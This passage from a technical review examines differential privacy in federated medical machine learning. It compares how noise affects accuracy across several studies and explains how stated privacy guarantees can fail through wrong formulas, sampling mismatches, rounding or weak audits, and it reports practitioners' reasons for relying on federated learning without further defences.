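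The fifth is a master's dissertation, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (Hoang, 2025). Hoang trained a network on 797 brain scans to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and grouped the research sites that made the scans into two, three or four clients. Each client added Gaussian noise to all its parameters before sending them, which is meant to hide the client's whole contribution.

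| Study and task | Clients | What the noise hides | ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Measure | Without noise | With noise | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerkouche and colleagues, November 2020 | 400 real counties | One county | 2 | R² | 0.96 | 0.93 | 15 |
| | | | 1 | R² | 0.96 | 0.07 | 15 |
| Kerkouche and colleagues, March 2022 | 400 real counties | One county | 2 | R² | 0.90 | 0.85 | 15 |
| | | | 1 | R² | 0.90 | −1.72 | 15 |
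| Rahman and colleagues, HIV risk | 13 real cities | One person | 22 | AUC | 0.628 | 0.629 | 5 |
| | | | 8 | AUC | 0.628 | 0.553 | 5 |
| | | | 4 | AUC | 0.628 | 0.524 | 5 |
| Sinhal and colleagues, chest X-rays | 4 artificial hospitals | One image | "Single-digit" | AUC | 0.862 | 0.859 (z = 0.5), 0.846 (z = 1) | Not stated |
| Makhanov and colleagues, normal or abnormal ultrasound | 8 artificial hospitals | One image | About 270, by their estimate | Accuracy | 96.4% | 85.8% | 1 |
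| Benign or malignant | | | | Accuracy | 88.3% | 68.4% | 1 |
| Normal, benign or malignant | | | | Accuracy | 84.3% | 54.8% | 1 |
| Hoang, Alzheimer's MRI | 2 groups of real sites | One client | 100 per round | Accuracy | 78.6% (pooled data) | 55.2% | 5 |
| | | | 2,000 per round | Accuracy | 78.6% (pooled data) | 75.6% | 5 |

R² measures how much of the variation in case numbers a forecast explains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Half of Hoang's test scans came from Alzheimer's patients, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

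### A near match can mean little

The forecasts at ε = 2 are the best in the table among those with a meaningful privacy guarantee. But Kerkouche and colleagues also tested simply predicting the average of the last seven days, which needs no machine learning and which any county can do with its own data.

| Average error of the forecast | November 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated model without noise | 23.4% | 18.1% |
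| Seven-day average | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| Federated model at ε = 2 | 25.6% | 23.6% |

Without noise, the federated model beat the simple rule by one or two points, and adding noise lowered its accuracy by more than that. The rule had an easy task because the team had already smoothed the case counts with the same seven-day average that the rule uses. The experiment shows that a model trained across 400 clients can tolerate client-level noise, but not that a health authority would gain by joining.

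Kerkouche and colleagues wanted to test the method on Germany's 10,786 communities, where the counts would be more sensitive. Community-level data were not available, so they assigned each county's cases to its communities at random. Adding noise then made no visible difference, even at ε = 0.3. They treated this as a warning sign, since the random data probably contained little for a model to learn.

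A poor baseline can also make noise look more harmful than it is. In the first version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues reported near-random results at every noise level and attributed them to the small size of the cities. The main cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With clipping but no noise, the model scored an AUC of 0.534 at the original rate of 0.005 and 0.651 at 0.2.

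Clipping alone raised accuracy in this experiment, and the team did not investigate why. This gain offset the loss from noise at ε = 22, so that model matches the ordinary noiseless model in the table. Compared with the clipped model without noise, adding noise lowered accuracy by about 0.02 at ε = 22 and 0.10 at ε = 8. At ε = 8 the federated model scored 0.553, while models that the cities trained alone averaged 0.565, so the cities gained nothing from working together.

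With noise, a DenseNet-121 network separated normal from abnormal ultrasound images with 82% to 85% accuracy at every setting Makhanov and colleagues tried, but its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was only about 0.78. Those two figures are compatible only if about 84% of the test images belonged to one class and the network put nearly every image in it, although the paper's own class counts put the larger class at 67%. Always choosing the larger class would then have scored about 84%, so the best noisy network, at 85.8%, had learned very little.

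That experiment also used an unusual amount of noise. Makhanov and colleagues' published algorithm adds the noise after dividing by the batch size instead of before, which makes it 32 times as strong with batches of 32. Their paper gives values of ε from below 1 to 30,250. If the code follows the published algorithm, the true ε is probably around 2, and the accuracy losses in the table result from a strict privacy guarantee.

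### Small sites need the most noise

The accuracy loss also varies across the wider literature. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies of centralised and federated training. It found that models for well-structured imaging tasks can keep their accuracy under differential privacy, but that strict privacy settings often cause severe losses, particularly with complex data or under-represented groups.

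The HIV experiment shows how much of this comes from cohort size. Each city drew batches of about 32 people. Bucharest had only 59 people, so each had about a one-in-two chance of being in each batch, and random sampling added little privacy. Rahman and colleagues calculated ε for sites of different sizes, using the same training schedule and a noise multiplier of 0.8.

| People at the site | ε |
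|---|---|
| 59 | 92.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |

That noise had no measurable effect on accuracy in the 13 cities. A federation of sites with 10,000 patients each should therefore be able to reach a single-digit ε with little loss of accuracy, though this experiment did not include a federation of that size. Reaching ε = 8 in Bucharest required a noise multiplier of about 4.4, at which accuracy collapsed.

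Merging sites has a similar effect. Combining the 13 cities into two clients lowered the worst ε from 92.9 to 25.5 with the same noise. The DARAH hospitals, which needed ε = 60 for their t-tests, had the same problem with even fewer patients in each group.

For client-level privacy, the number of clients matters instead. With the same model and settings, ten hospitals would have 40 times as much noise in their average as the 400 German counties. In Hoang's federation of two clients, at ε = 100 per round, each parameter received noise with a standard deviation of only about 5% of the clipping bound. But across a million parameters, the noise vector is 48 times as long as the bound, which is enough to obscure the update.

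Hoang's adaptive method reached 80.4% accuracy with two clients and a starting ε of 2,000, slightly higher than training on pooled data. It did so by raising ε during training and adding less noise to parts of the network whose parameters varied little. Less noise means weaker privacy, so the improvement of five to seven points over fixed noise was not achieved at equal privacy.

### Smaller models and public pretraining

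A smaller model should lose less accuracy because it receives less noise in total, but there is little medical evidence for this. Rahman and colleagues compared their network of 9,857 parameters with a logistic regression of 52, whose noise vector should be about 14 times shorter. With a noise multiplier of 0.8, the smaller model scored 0.663 and the larger one 0.650, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not compare the two models at ε = 8, where a difference would matter.

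Small models trained on tabular data can be accurate under differential privacy when the task is easy. Makhanov and colleagues report that Alsenani and colleagues reached 96.1% accuracy at ε = 1.9 on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which consist of measurements of cell samples.

In the ultrasound experiment, the largest network, VGG19, did best at telling normal from abnormal images. It has 144 million parameters and scored 85.8%, while MobileNetV2, with 3.4 million, scored 70.3%. Makhanov and colleagues suggest that shortcuts between layers amplify the noise in some designs. Batch normalisation probably lowers scores too. It rescales each example using the rest of its batch, which mixes information between records and so works badly with DP-SGD. The three networks that do not use it in their standard form, VGG16, VGG19 and a vision transformer, scored highest. Hoang replaced batch normalisation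 with a method that treats each example separately, as did Rahman and colleagues.

Pretraining on public data helps because it uses none of the privacy budget. The model starts with useful features, so it needs fewer noisy steps, as Google found with Gboard. The team can also train only the last layers of the network. Sinhal and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, and lost at most 0.016 of AUC. Their method also stores compressed summaries of earlier cases, which they credit with making the model more resilient to noise.

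Pretraining alone is not enough to preserve accuracy. Makhanov and colleagues also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, and lost between 11 and 29 points. The two experiments differed in the number of images and the strength of the noise, among other things. Neither team trained a version without pretraining for comparison, so neither measured how much pretraining contributes on medical data.

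### Adding the noise once

In all three record-level experiments, each site added the full amount of noise itself. With distributed noise, the sites would split that amount between them and use secure aggregation. For 13 sites of equal size, this would cut the standard deviation of the noise in the average by a factor of 3.6.

None of the five experiments tested sharing the noise, but the HIV results allow an estimate of its effect. To give Bucharest an ε of 8, each city had to add noise with a multiplier of 4.4. If the 13 cities shared that noise equally, each would use a multiplier of 1.2. The model scored 0.553 at 4.4 and 0.647 at 1.2, which is about the same as with no noise. Sharing the noise might therefore recover nearly all the accuracy lost at ε = 8.

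DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, so the cities would have to take their steps in unison and run secure aggregation for each one. That would require a few hundred secure sums, compared with 30 if they ran one per round. Masking, encryption and aggregation took 34 milliseconds per round when Rahman and colleagues simulated them on one machine, without the key exchange and handling of participants that drop out that a real protocol needs. This would probably be practical for a model of 9,857 parameters, but an image network with 25 million would be far slower.

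Mohammadi and colleagues describe two other designs that combine cryptography with noise. One adds noise at each training step. The other adds it only once, after training, to preserve accuracy. The second design protects the finished model but relies on the cryptography to hide everything before then.

Splitting the noise among participants doesn't improve accuracy when a trusted server already adds it once, as in the COVID-19 forecasts. If each county had added the full amount of noise itself, the average would have been 20 times as noisy. *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) also adds the noise on the server, for a model that outlines brain tumours.

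Secure aggregation without noise reduces accuracy only slightly. In Hoang's experiment, adding it lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 78.2% for three clients and from 78.6% to 76.4% for four. The protocol rounds the parameters, which may explain some of the difference, but the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend secure aggregation as the practical starting point for hospitals, with differential privacy added when a project requires a formal guarantee.

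### Which patients lose the most?

Average accuracy can hide large losses for small groups. Patients who differ from the majority tend to produce larger gradients, and clipping shrinks those the most. There are also fewer of them, so their combined signal is weaker while the noise stays the same. Mohammadi and colleagues found that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others, to a degree that varies with the data and the task. Most of the studies they reviewed did not check for this.

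Rahman and colleagues compared the model's results by city. The share of HIV-positive people that the model identified differed by 47 percentage points between the best and worst city without noise, and by 48 with it. This is weak evidence that noise doesn't widen the gap, because four of the cities had fewer than ten HIV-positive people in the test data, which makes the estimates very uncertain. The team also ran the comparison at ε = 93, where the noise had not affected overall accuracy either.

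At stricter privacy settings, who gets flagged for testing starts to depend on the random numbers used in training. When the team trained the model five times at ε = 8, changing only those numbers, the share of HIV-positive people identified ranged from 12% to 73%. At ε = 4 it ranged from 8% to 92%, so a clinic that trained the model once would not know where in these ranges its model fell.

Kerkouche and colleagues compared counties grouped by population, from under 50,000 people to over 500,000, and found similar percentage errors in every group. Clipping probably helped, because it stops large counties from dominating the average. The data contained no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so the comparison doesn't show whether errors differ between those groups.

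### What size of federation is workable?

Record-level privacy looks workable when each site has several thousand patients and the model starts from public pretraining. The chest X-ray experiment comes closest to these conditions. Its smallest artificial hospital had about 6,500 patients, and the model lost little accuracy. Sinhal and colleagues report that ε was in single digits, but don't give a value for either noise level. The calculation for HIV sites of 10,000 people, with ε = 5.2, also suggests that record-level privacy can work at large sites. With around 100 patients per site, the only models that kept their accuracy had an ε of 22 or more.

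Hiding whole institutions worked with 400 clients at ε = 2 but failed at ε = 1. With two clients, it failed at any ε low enough to give meaningful privacy. These experiments did not test federations between those sizes, which include nearly every hospital federation. The noise calculation suggests that a federation of 10 or 20 hospitals would get results much closer to those of Hoang's two clients than to those of the 400 counties.

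Even a single-digit ε may guarantee less privacy than it seems to. Rahman and colleagues calculated the largest possible gap between how often an attacker correctly identifies people in the training data and how often the attacker wrongly flags people outside it. The limit is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2, 0.96 at ε = 4 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits. A simple membership attack on the HIV models had an AUC of only 0.56 even without noise. But a hospital that wants a mathematical guarantee against a successful attack needs an ε nearer 1 or 2, and at those values the HIV model was close to guessing.

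The strength of the evidence varies. Kerkouche and colleagues averaged results over 15 runs, while Rahman and colleagues and Hoang each averaged over five. Makhanov and colleagues ran each experiment once and could not rule out that images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data. Artificial hospitals also share scanners, staff and labelling habits, so models that do well on them may do worse across real ones. Even the 13 cities followed a single survey protocol, in 2013 and 2014.

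None of the five teams trained a model across institutions that each held their own data. The Swedish registry study did run on separate computers, but its filter discarded updates at random as well as adding noise, so its accuracy loss can't be attributed to the noise alone. The X-ray experiment protected individual images, although its patients had more than three images each on average. Protecting all of a patient's records together would take more noise, and none of the experiments measured the resulting loss of accuracy for patients with several records.

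## When does a stated privacy guarantee fail to hold?

A stated ε comes from a proof, so it holds only if the training meets the proof's assumptions. Some studies set the noise with the wrong formula, leave part of the privacy loss out of the total, or pick batches differently from the way the accounting assumes. These errors don't show in the finished model, which predicts equally well whether or not its guarantee is valid.

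### The Gaussian formula above ε = 1

The textbook rule sets the noise multiplier at √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, but its proof covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang's exact condition applies at every ε, so we can check the rule by putting its multiplier into that condition and computing the δ that the noise achieves.

For δ = 10⁻⁵, the rule gives z = 4.845/ε. At ε = 10, z is 0.4845, so 1/(2z) = 1.032 and εz = 4.845. The true δ is

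$$\Phi(1.032-4.845)-e^{10}\,\Phi(-1.032-4.845)=6.9\times 10^{-5}-4.6\times 10^{-5}=2.3\times 10^{-5}$$

At ε = 50, 1/(2z) rises to 5.160 while εz stays at 4.845:

$$\Phi(5.160-4.845)-e^{50}\,\Phi(-5.160-4.845)=0.624-0.038=0.586$$

The true δ is therefore about twice the stated value at ε = 10 and about 59,000 times as large at ε = 50. In the worst case at ε = 50, there is a 0.624 chance that an output is more than e⁵⁰ times as likely with a patient's data as without it.

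The rule fails at large ε because it sets the noise in inverse proportion to ε. The average privacy loss is 1/(2z²), so under the rule it grows with the square of ε and exceeds ε once ε passes about 47.

| Stated ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Multiplier from the rule | Multiplier needed | True δ at the stated ε | True ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 |
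| 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.4 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 25 |
| 50 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.59 | 96 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that the rule fails above ε = 8.43 for δ = 10⁻⁵ and above ε = 7.47 for δ = 10⁻³. Between ε = 1 and those values, the rule adds enough noise, although its proof doesn't cover that range.

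The misuse does little damage near ε = 10, where the true figure is 10.4. At ε = 50 the claim is badly wrong, but even the correct noise for ε = 50 guarantees very little. Anyone who wants a formula can use the one in *A closed form scale bound for the (ε, δ)-differentially private Gaussian Mechanism* (2020), which holds for every ε. For δ up to 0.5 and a sensitivity of Δ, the standard deviation is

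$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon\sqrt{2}}\left(\sqrt{L+\varepsilon}+\sqrt{L}\right),\qquad L=-\ln\big(4\delta(1-\delta)\big)$$

At ε = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives 0.155Δ, slightly more than the 0.150Δ needed.

### Who has used the rule this way?

Zhao and colleagues list 12 papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the rule, or an older version of it, where it fails. Most of them set ε at about 10. Their noise was between 1% and 30% too small, and the largest shortfall was in a paper that used ε values up to 31.6.

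Two recent papers on industrial networks still give the rule without its limit on ε. *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT* uses it to choose the noise. *Quantum-aware secure blockchain intrusion detection system for industrial IoT networks* uses it to calculate ε from the noise, which is riskier because very small noise then yields a large ε that isn't valid. Leaving out the limit is harmless if the ε used is small.

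A medical example is *FFT-GA-BC* (Nasir, Rehmat and colleagues, 2026), which describes a federated system for classifying genetic variants. The paper calls the classical rule the "analytic Gaussian mechanism", Balle and Wang's name for the rule's replacement, and states no limit on ε. It tests ε from 0.1 to 50 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and says that at ε = 50 the guarantee "still holds mathematically" but is too weak to matter.

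The stated guarantee is false if the code followed the published formula, but the reported noise doesn't match that formula. With a clipping bound of 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.84 at ε = 1 and 0.097 at ε = 50, whereas the reported values are about 3.76 and 0.67. Noise of 0.67 would be ample for ε = 50, and 3.76 is just enough for ε = 1 in a single round. The guarantee may therefore hold for the experiment but not for the method as published.

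No patient was at risk, because the 950 records were synthetic. They also contained almost no information about the labels, so every model performed at chance level. Nasir and colleagues acknowledge that this is why noise appeared to reduce accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Haq and Lakshmanna (2026), in *Adaptive federated learning with differential privacy for multi-class respiratory disease recognition*, classified lung sounds in a simulation with five clients. They used ε = 5 per round and acknowledged that the rule for setting the noise assumes ε of at most 1. As the table shows, the rule still gives enough noise at ε = 5.

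A stated privacy guarantee can fail when the sensitivity is set too low. One paper sets it at 1, which is a bound for a single list of class probabilities, but adds the noise to a whole matrix of predictions. One training recording can affect every row of that matrix, so the true sensitivity may be several times larger, and the noise too small for the stated guarantee. The paper also calculates its accuracy of 97.55% before adding the noise and presents this as an advantage, but that figure describes an output with no privacy guarantee.

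### What a stated ε should come with

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, finalised in 2025) arranges the things to check as a pyramid. ε and the unit of privacy are at the top, but the guarantee also depends on the layers below: correct algorithms and software, realistic assumptions about whom people have to trust, and security for the raw data. The guidelines also describe common pitfalls, which NIST calls privacy hazards.

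A stated ε may cover only one round of training rather than the whole run. Nasir and colleagues recommend ε = 1 for clinical use, but that is a per-round figure, and their own total for 50 rounds is 15.04. They used a convenient setting in the conversion formula. The best setting would give about 10.8, and exact accounting gives 9.3, still far above 1. Haq and Lakshmanna do state their total, which is 100 over 20 rounds. Exact accounting would lower it to about 30 if the sensitivity were right. SVTPrivacy's epsilon setting and DARAH's per-row budgets raised the same problem of accounting for the whole run.

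For Gaussian noise, ε is meaningful only when stated with δ. In a single round, z = 3.73 gives ε = 0.64 at δ = 10⁻³, ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A study can therefore report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ, without changing the training.

Haq and Lakshmanna don't say whether their unit of privacy is a recording, a patient or a client. Their dataset has 920 recordings from 126 patients, or about seven each. If the unit is a recording, the privacy loss for a patient with seven recordings is 49 times the loss for one recording, measured in ρ.

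Every tuning run on private data uses some of the privacy budget, even if the team discards the model. Suppose a team trains ten models, each with ε = 1 and no privacy benefit from sampling, and publishes the best one. A safe total ε for all ten is about 3.6. Nasir and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose 53 of 136 features, scoring hundreds of candidate sets against the real labels before adding any noise. Haq and Lakshmanna tuned their classifier with a grid search. Neither study counted this use of the data toward its privacy budget.

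If a team sets the clipping bound by looking at the private updates, the bound reveals information about them. The three hospitals in the earlier example had updates of length 0.41, 0.14 and 0.10. If the server sets C to the longest one, C is 0.41 when hospital A takes part and 0.14 when it doesn't. The noise is then about three times as large with A present, and an observer who sees thousands of noisy parameters can easily measure the difference.

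Varsani's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025), describes a milder version, in which the bound follows the 90th percentile or a moving average of the observed gradient lengths. One unusual client shifts a percentile less than a maximum, but the team still has to account for the privacy loss. Google's trial runs for Gboard properly accounted for this loss by using a noisy count to adjust the bound. Two of the three methods in Varsani's thesis assume that the sensitivity has a fixed limit but don't clip, so nothing enforces the limit.

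**Trust.** Kerkouche and colleagues set a good example in their work on COVID-19 forecasts by stating that the server is trusted, that it sees each county's clipped update, and that attacks by the server, including gradient inversion, are outside their threat model. Whether the server really adds the noise is a separate question, and Google moved to trusted hardware to answer it.

These items are easy to check when a study reports them, and four medical studies differ widely on this.

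| Study | Stated ε | Does it cover every round? | Whom does it hide? | Is the noise level reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasir and colleagues | 1 (recommended) | No, the total is 15.04 | One record | Yes, but it doesn't match the formula |
| Haq and Lakshmanna | 5 per round | No, but they state a total of 100 | Not stated | Yes, through the formula |
| Shukla, Rajkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning with differential privacy for breast cancer diagnosis* | 1.9 | The methods section doesn't say | Sometimes a data point, sometimes a client | Not in the methods section |
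| Rahman and colleagues | 22.1 to 224.1 | Yes | One patient, at the worst-placed site | Yes |

Makhanov and colleagues credit Alsenani and colleagues with a result that is probably Shukla and colleagues', since the dataset, ε and accuracy are the same. Readers can't check ε = 1.9 without the noise multiplier or the number of rounds. Their methods section also mentions ε = 1.0 as the setting.

Rahman and colleagues look worst in the table because they calculated the guarantee for patients at the smallest site. Their noise levels had nominal ε targets between about 1 and 8, but the calculated ε ranged from 22.1 for the strongest noise to 224.1 for the weakest. Other studies with around 100 patients per site might find something similar if they did the same calculation.

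A paper needs to report only a few values for others to check its privacy guarantee. *FedMamba-IoMT*, a study of intrusion detection for networks of medical devices, lists the noise multiplier and sampling rate for each dataset and each ε, so others can repeat the calculation.

### Sampling on paper, shuffling in the code

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, which includes each record in each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most training code instead shuffles the records and splits them into batches of equal size, so each record appears exactly once per pass. Shuffling is faster because Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size, which modern hardware handles badly. Abadi and colleagues noted in their original paper on DP-SGD that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the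 analysis. Many later teams did the same without saying so.

Shuffling can give much weaker privacy than Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.99 under shuffling. With a multiplier of 1.3, it is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling. At the 0.5 multiplier, shuffling gives almost no more privacy than processing the records in a fixed, known order, for which ε is 10.997.

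Shuffling leaks more than Poisson sampling because its batches have a fixed size, so a batch that contains the target's record contains one fewer of the others. An attacker who knows what the other records contribute can look for the batch where their contribution falls short, and so find the target's place in the order. Under Poisson sampling, one record's presence in a batch doesn't affect which others are included.

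For a large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, so there is no simple conversion between the two. But Chua and colleagues point out that shuffling is never less private than using a fixed order. A team that shuffles can therefore safely fall back on treating each pass through the data as one noisy release, with no benefit from sampling. With z = 4 and 20 passes, that gives ε ≈ 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whatever the batch size.

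*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) notes that the proof of the gap covered only a single pass. It also cites work by Lebeda and colleagues showing that independent fixed-size batches give a weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling. A hospital is safest running the sampling that its accounting assumes. The Opacus library, which MediNet uses and NVIDIA recommends for FLARE, offers Poisson sampling as an option, and a hospital's dataset is usually small enough that the extra computation doesn't matter.

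### What can an audit detect?

An audit tests a guarantee by attacking it. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, used one to measure how much shuffled training really leaks:

1. The auditor picks a target record and trains the model many times. Some runs include the target, and the others have a blank record in its place.
2. For each run, an attacker examines the output and guesses whether the target was there.
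3. The auditor counts the errors. α is the rate at which the attacker wrongly reports the target as present, and β is the rate at which the attacker misses it. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the upper end of a confidence interval for each.
4. The auditor converts the error rates into the smallest ε that is compatible with them.

Differential privacy limits how low both error rates can be at once, so the audit's estimate is

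$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}}=\ln\frac{1-\beta-\delta}{\alpha}$$

or the same expression with α and β exchanged, if that is larger. Suppose the attacker raises false alarms at most 5% of the time and misses the target at most 20% of the time. Then ε is at least ln(0.80/0.05) ≈ 2.8, and a stated guarantee of ε = 1 must be false.

Annamalai and colleagues found leakage of up to four times the stated ε. When they trained a small network on pictures of clothing with a stated ε of 1, the audited ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, so the audit found no violation. Two common shortcuts did worse. At a stated ε of 0.1, shuffling only part of the data at a time gave an audited ε of 0.29, and forming the batches before shuffling their order gave 1.00. These shortcuts appeared in 2.6% of the public repositories for ordinary, non-private machine learning that they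 examined.

The large gaps usually appeared only with small batches and a strong attacker who could insert specially designed gradients during training. Annamalai and colleagues stress that a guarantee should hold in those conditions too. Hospitals tend to use small batches, so the finding matters more for them than for companies with large datasets.

Audits can disprove a privacy guarantee, and some have exposed programming errors that left models with much less protection than claimed. Passing an audit doesn't prove a guarantee true, because a better attack may exist. The number of runs also limits what an audit can find. With 1,000 runs of each kind, even if the attacker never makes a mistake, the true error rates could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit can't report an ε above about 5.8. Such an audit couldn't refute a claim of ε = 50 even if the code added no noise.

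Training a model thousands of times also takes too much computation for most hospital projects. Some methods need only one run, but Annamalai and colleagues rejected them because their estimates are too loose. Audit results also depend on details such as the scoring function. In one comparison in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), changing only that function moved the audited ε between 0 and 1.37, while the model's test accuracy stayed at about 71%. An audited ε of 0 therefore doesn't show that a model leaks nothing.

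### Noise on ordinary computers

Rounding can also break a guarantee, because the numbers a computer can store are much denser near zero than near one. Suppose a true value is either 0 or 1, depending on whether a patient took part, and the noisy result is close to 0.3. If the true value was 0, the result can be any storable number in that region. If it was 1, the computer added noise of about −0.7, and storable numbers of that size are twice as far apart, so half of the storable results near 0.3 are impossible. An observer who sees one of those results knows that the true value was 0, so no finite ε holds, and δ is far above its stated value.

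An attacker needs the last binary digit of the output to do this. The audits described above would usually miss it, since their attackers look at the overall size and direction of the gradients. The whole-number noise of the discrete Gaussian and Skellam mechanisms avoids the problem, because every result is possible with or without the patient's data.

The guarantee can also fail if the random numbers are predictable. Haq and Lakshmanna fixed the random seed at 42 for the whole experiment so that others could reproduce it. This is good practice in a simulation on public data, but if a hospital reused such a script, anyone who knew the seed could generate the same noise and subtract it. Software for real patients needs unpredictable random numbers and a secret seed.

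### How to read a large ε

Even a correct ε may be hard to interpret when it is large. *FedSMOTE-DP*, another study of medical-device networks, labels ε = 3 "strong" privacy and ε = 10 "moderate". *FedMamba-IoMT* notes that healthcare has no agreed standard for ε and that recent studies use values from 0.1 to 10, and it cites the draft of NIST's guidelines.

A large ε formally guarantees very little. At ε = 10, the insurer in the earlier example could go from a 1 in 1,000 suspicion that a patient was in a study to 96% confidence. The audits weaken the usual argument that only an unrealistically well-informed attacker could get so far. At a stated ε of 1 and batches of 1,000, the attacker reached an ε of 0.96, nearly the theoretical limit. Hiding the intermediate models doesn't reliably help. *Scalable DP-SGD* cites a proof that, in general, releasing only the final model gives no better guarantee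 for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling than releasing the intermediate models too.

The opposing view is that noise far too weak for a good ε still defeats the attacks that people actually carry out. The arithmetic of the Gaussian mechanism supports this for reconstruction. At ε = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the correct noise multiplier is 0.15. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is then about 150 times as long as the clipped update, so one such update gives an attacker almost no information for reconstructing an unknown scan.

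An attacker who already has the scan can do much better, by calculating the update that the scan would produce and checking the noisy update for it in that one direction. There the signal is C and the noise is only 0.15C, so the attacker would almost never be wrong. Even reconstruction becomes plausible if the model is small. The neural network in the Swedish registry study has 66 parameters, so the noise would be only about 1.2 times as long as the update.

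Experiments on medical data offer weaker support than they seem to. Shukla and colleagues report that the risk from a membership attack fell from 0.75 to 0.52, where 0.5 is probably guessing. But they compared a centrally trained model without noise to a federated model with noise, so the noise may not have caused the improvement. Also, ε = 1.9 isn't large. The membership attack in the HIV study barely beat guessing even without noise, so its failure against a noisy model wouldn't show whether the noise helped.

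A large ε is better than no noise, and it can be a reasonable defence against strangers who want to reconstruct records from a big model. But it gives little assurance against an insurer, employer or relative who already holds a patient's record and wants to know whether that patient was in the study.

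## Why do practitioners rely on federated learning without further defences?

People who say that practitioners over-trust federated learning may mean that practitioners mistakenly believe a model is private because the patient records never left the hospital. They may instead mean that practitioners know updates can leak but choose to rely on contracts and on partners they know. Explaining gradient inversion might change what the first group does, but the second group has usually heard of it. There is better evidence for the deliberate choice, because practitioners have described it in interviews and papers. No study found so far measures how common the mistaken belief is.

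### What 21 practitioners reported

The most direct evidence comes from *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025), which reports interviews with 21 people between May and September 2025. Four worked for client organisations that own the data, ten worked for platforms that supply software and support, and seven were researchers. Nine of the 21 worked on healthcare, and 11 discussed systems that organisations had successfully deployed. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the questions varied by role.

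All the interviewees said their projects ran under legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts covered how training would run, what data each partner had to supply, who could use the model, and the penalties for breaking the rules. Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator, which signed up the partners, combined their updates and monitored the training. The coordinator was usually the client that led the consortium, though platforms sometimes shared the work.

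Some clients prefer to deal only with a coordinator. An interviewee at a financial organisation said that external clients "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients". This complicates secure aggregation, which relies on secrets shared between pairs of clients. The server can relay the messages, but the clients then need a way to check that the keys come from each other.

Some interviewees were working on homomorphic encryption or differential privacy, while others said their projects didn't need such techniques. One of the latter worked for a healthcare platform still at the proof-of-concept stage. To convince partners, the platform explains that no data leave the hospital, and points to its accreditations and its specialist in governance and regulation. The interviewee said the nature of the collaborations did not require more.

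That answer shows both kinds of trust. The platform considered further defences and decided against them, but it reassures its partners partly by telling them that no data leave. A partner could easily take this to mean that no information about its patients leaves either.

Clients also talked more about models and data than about privacy, which platforms emphasised along with systems and standards. Clients worried about losing a competitive advantage, and about whether partners with little data would gain more from the shared model than those with a lot. When interviewees raised privacy, they consistently described legal requirements as a major obstacle. Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning and found little research on those requirements, and more on leakage from models.

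Kuo and colleagues' study supports the explanation that practitioners deliberately choose to rely on federated learning alone, but it doesn't show how often they do. They don't say how many interviewees thought further defences unnecessary, or which defences the 11 deployed systems used. Their list of questions for clients included whether federated learning alone was enough to protect privacy, which risks clients knew about, and how much they relied on trust or contracts, but the paper doesn't tally the answers. Everyone they interviewed had some expertise in federated learning, so the study can't show what a hospital director or an ethics committee believes.

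### Why adding a defence is hard

Even a team that wants stronger protection may not have the staff to provide it. Almost all interviewees said that federations need a wide range of skills, including machine learning, computer systems and networks, and that few people have them all. In one healthcare project, hospital IT departments refused to give the team administrator access, so its researchers expected to have to install the system in person at some hospitals. Another interviewee said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets.

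Differential privacy requires another kind of expertise. Someone has to choose the unit of privacy, set the clipping bound and add up the privacy loss correctly. Researchers who publish on the subject have made mistakes in these steps, as the previous section showed, so a hospital without a specialist has good reason to hesitate before using it.

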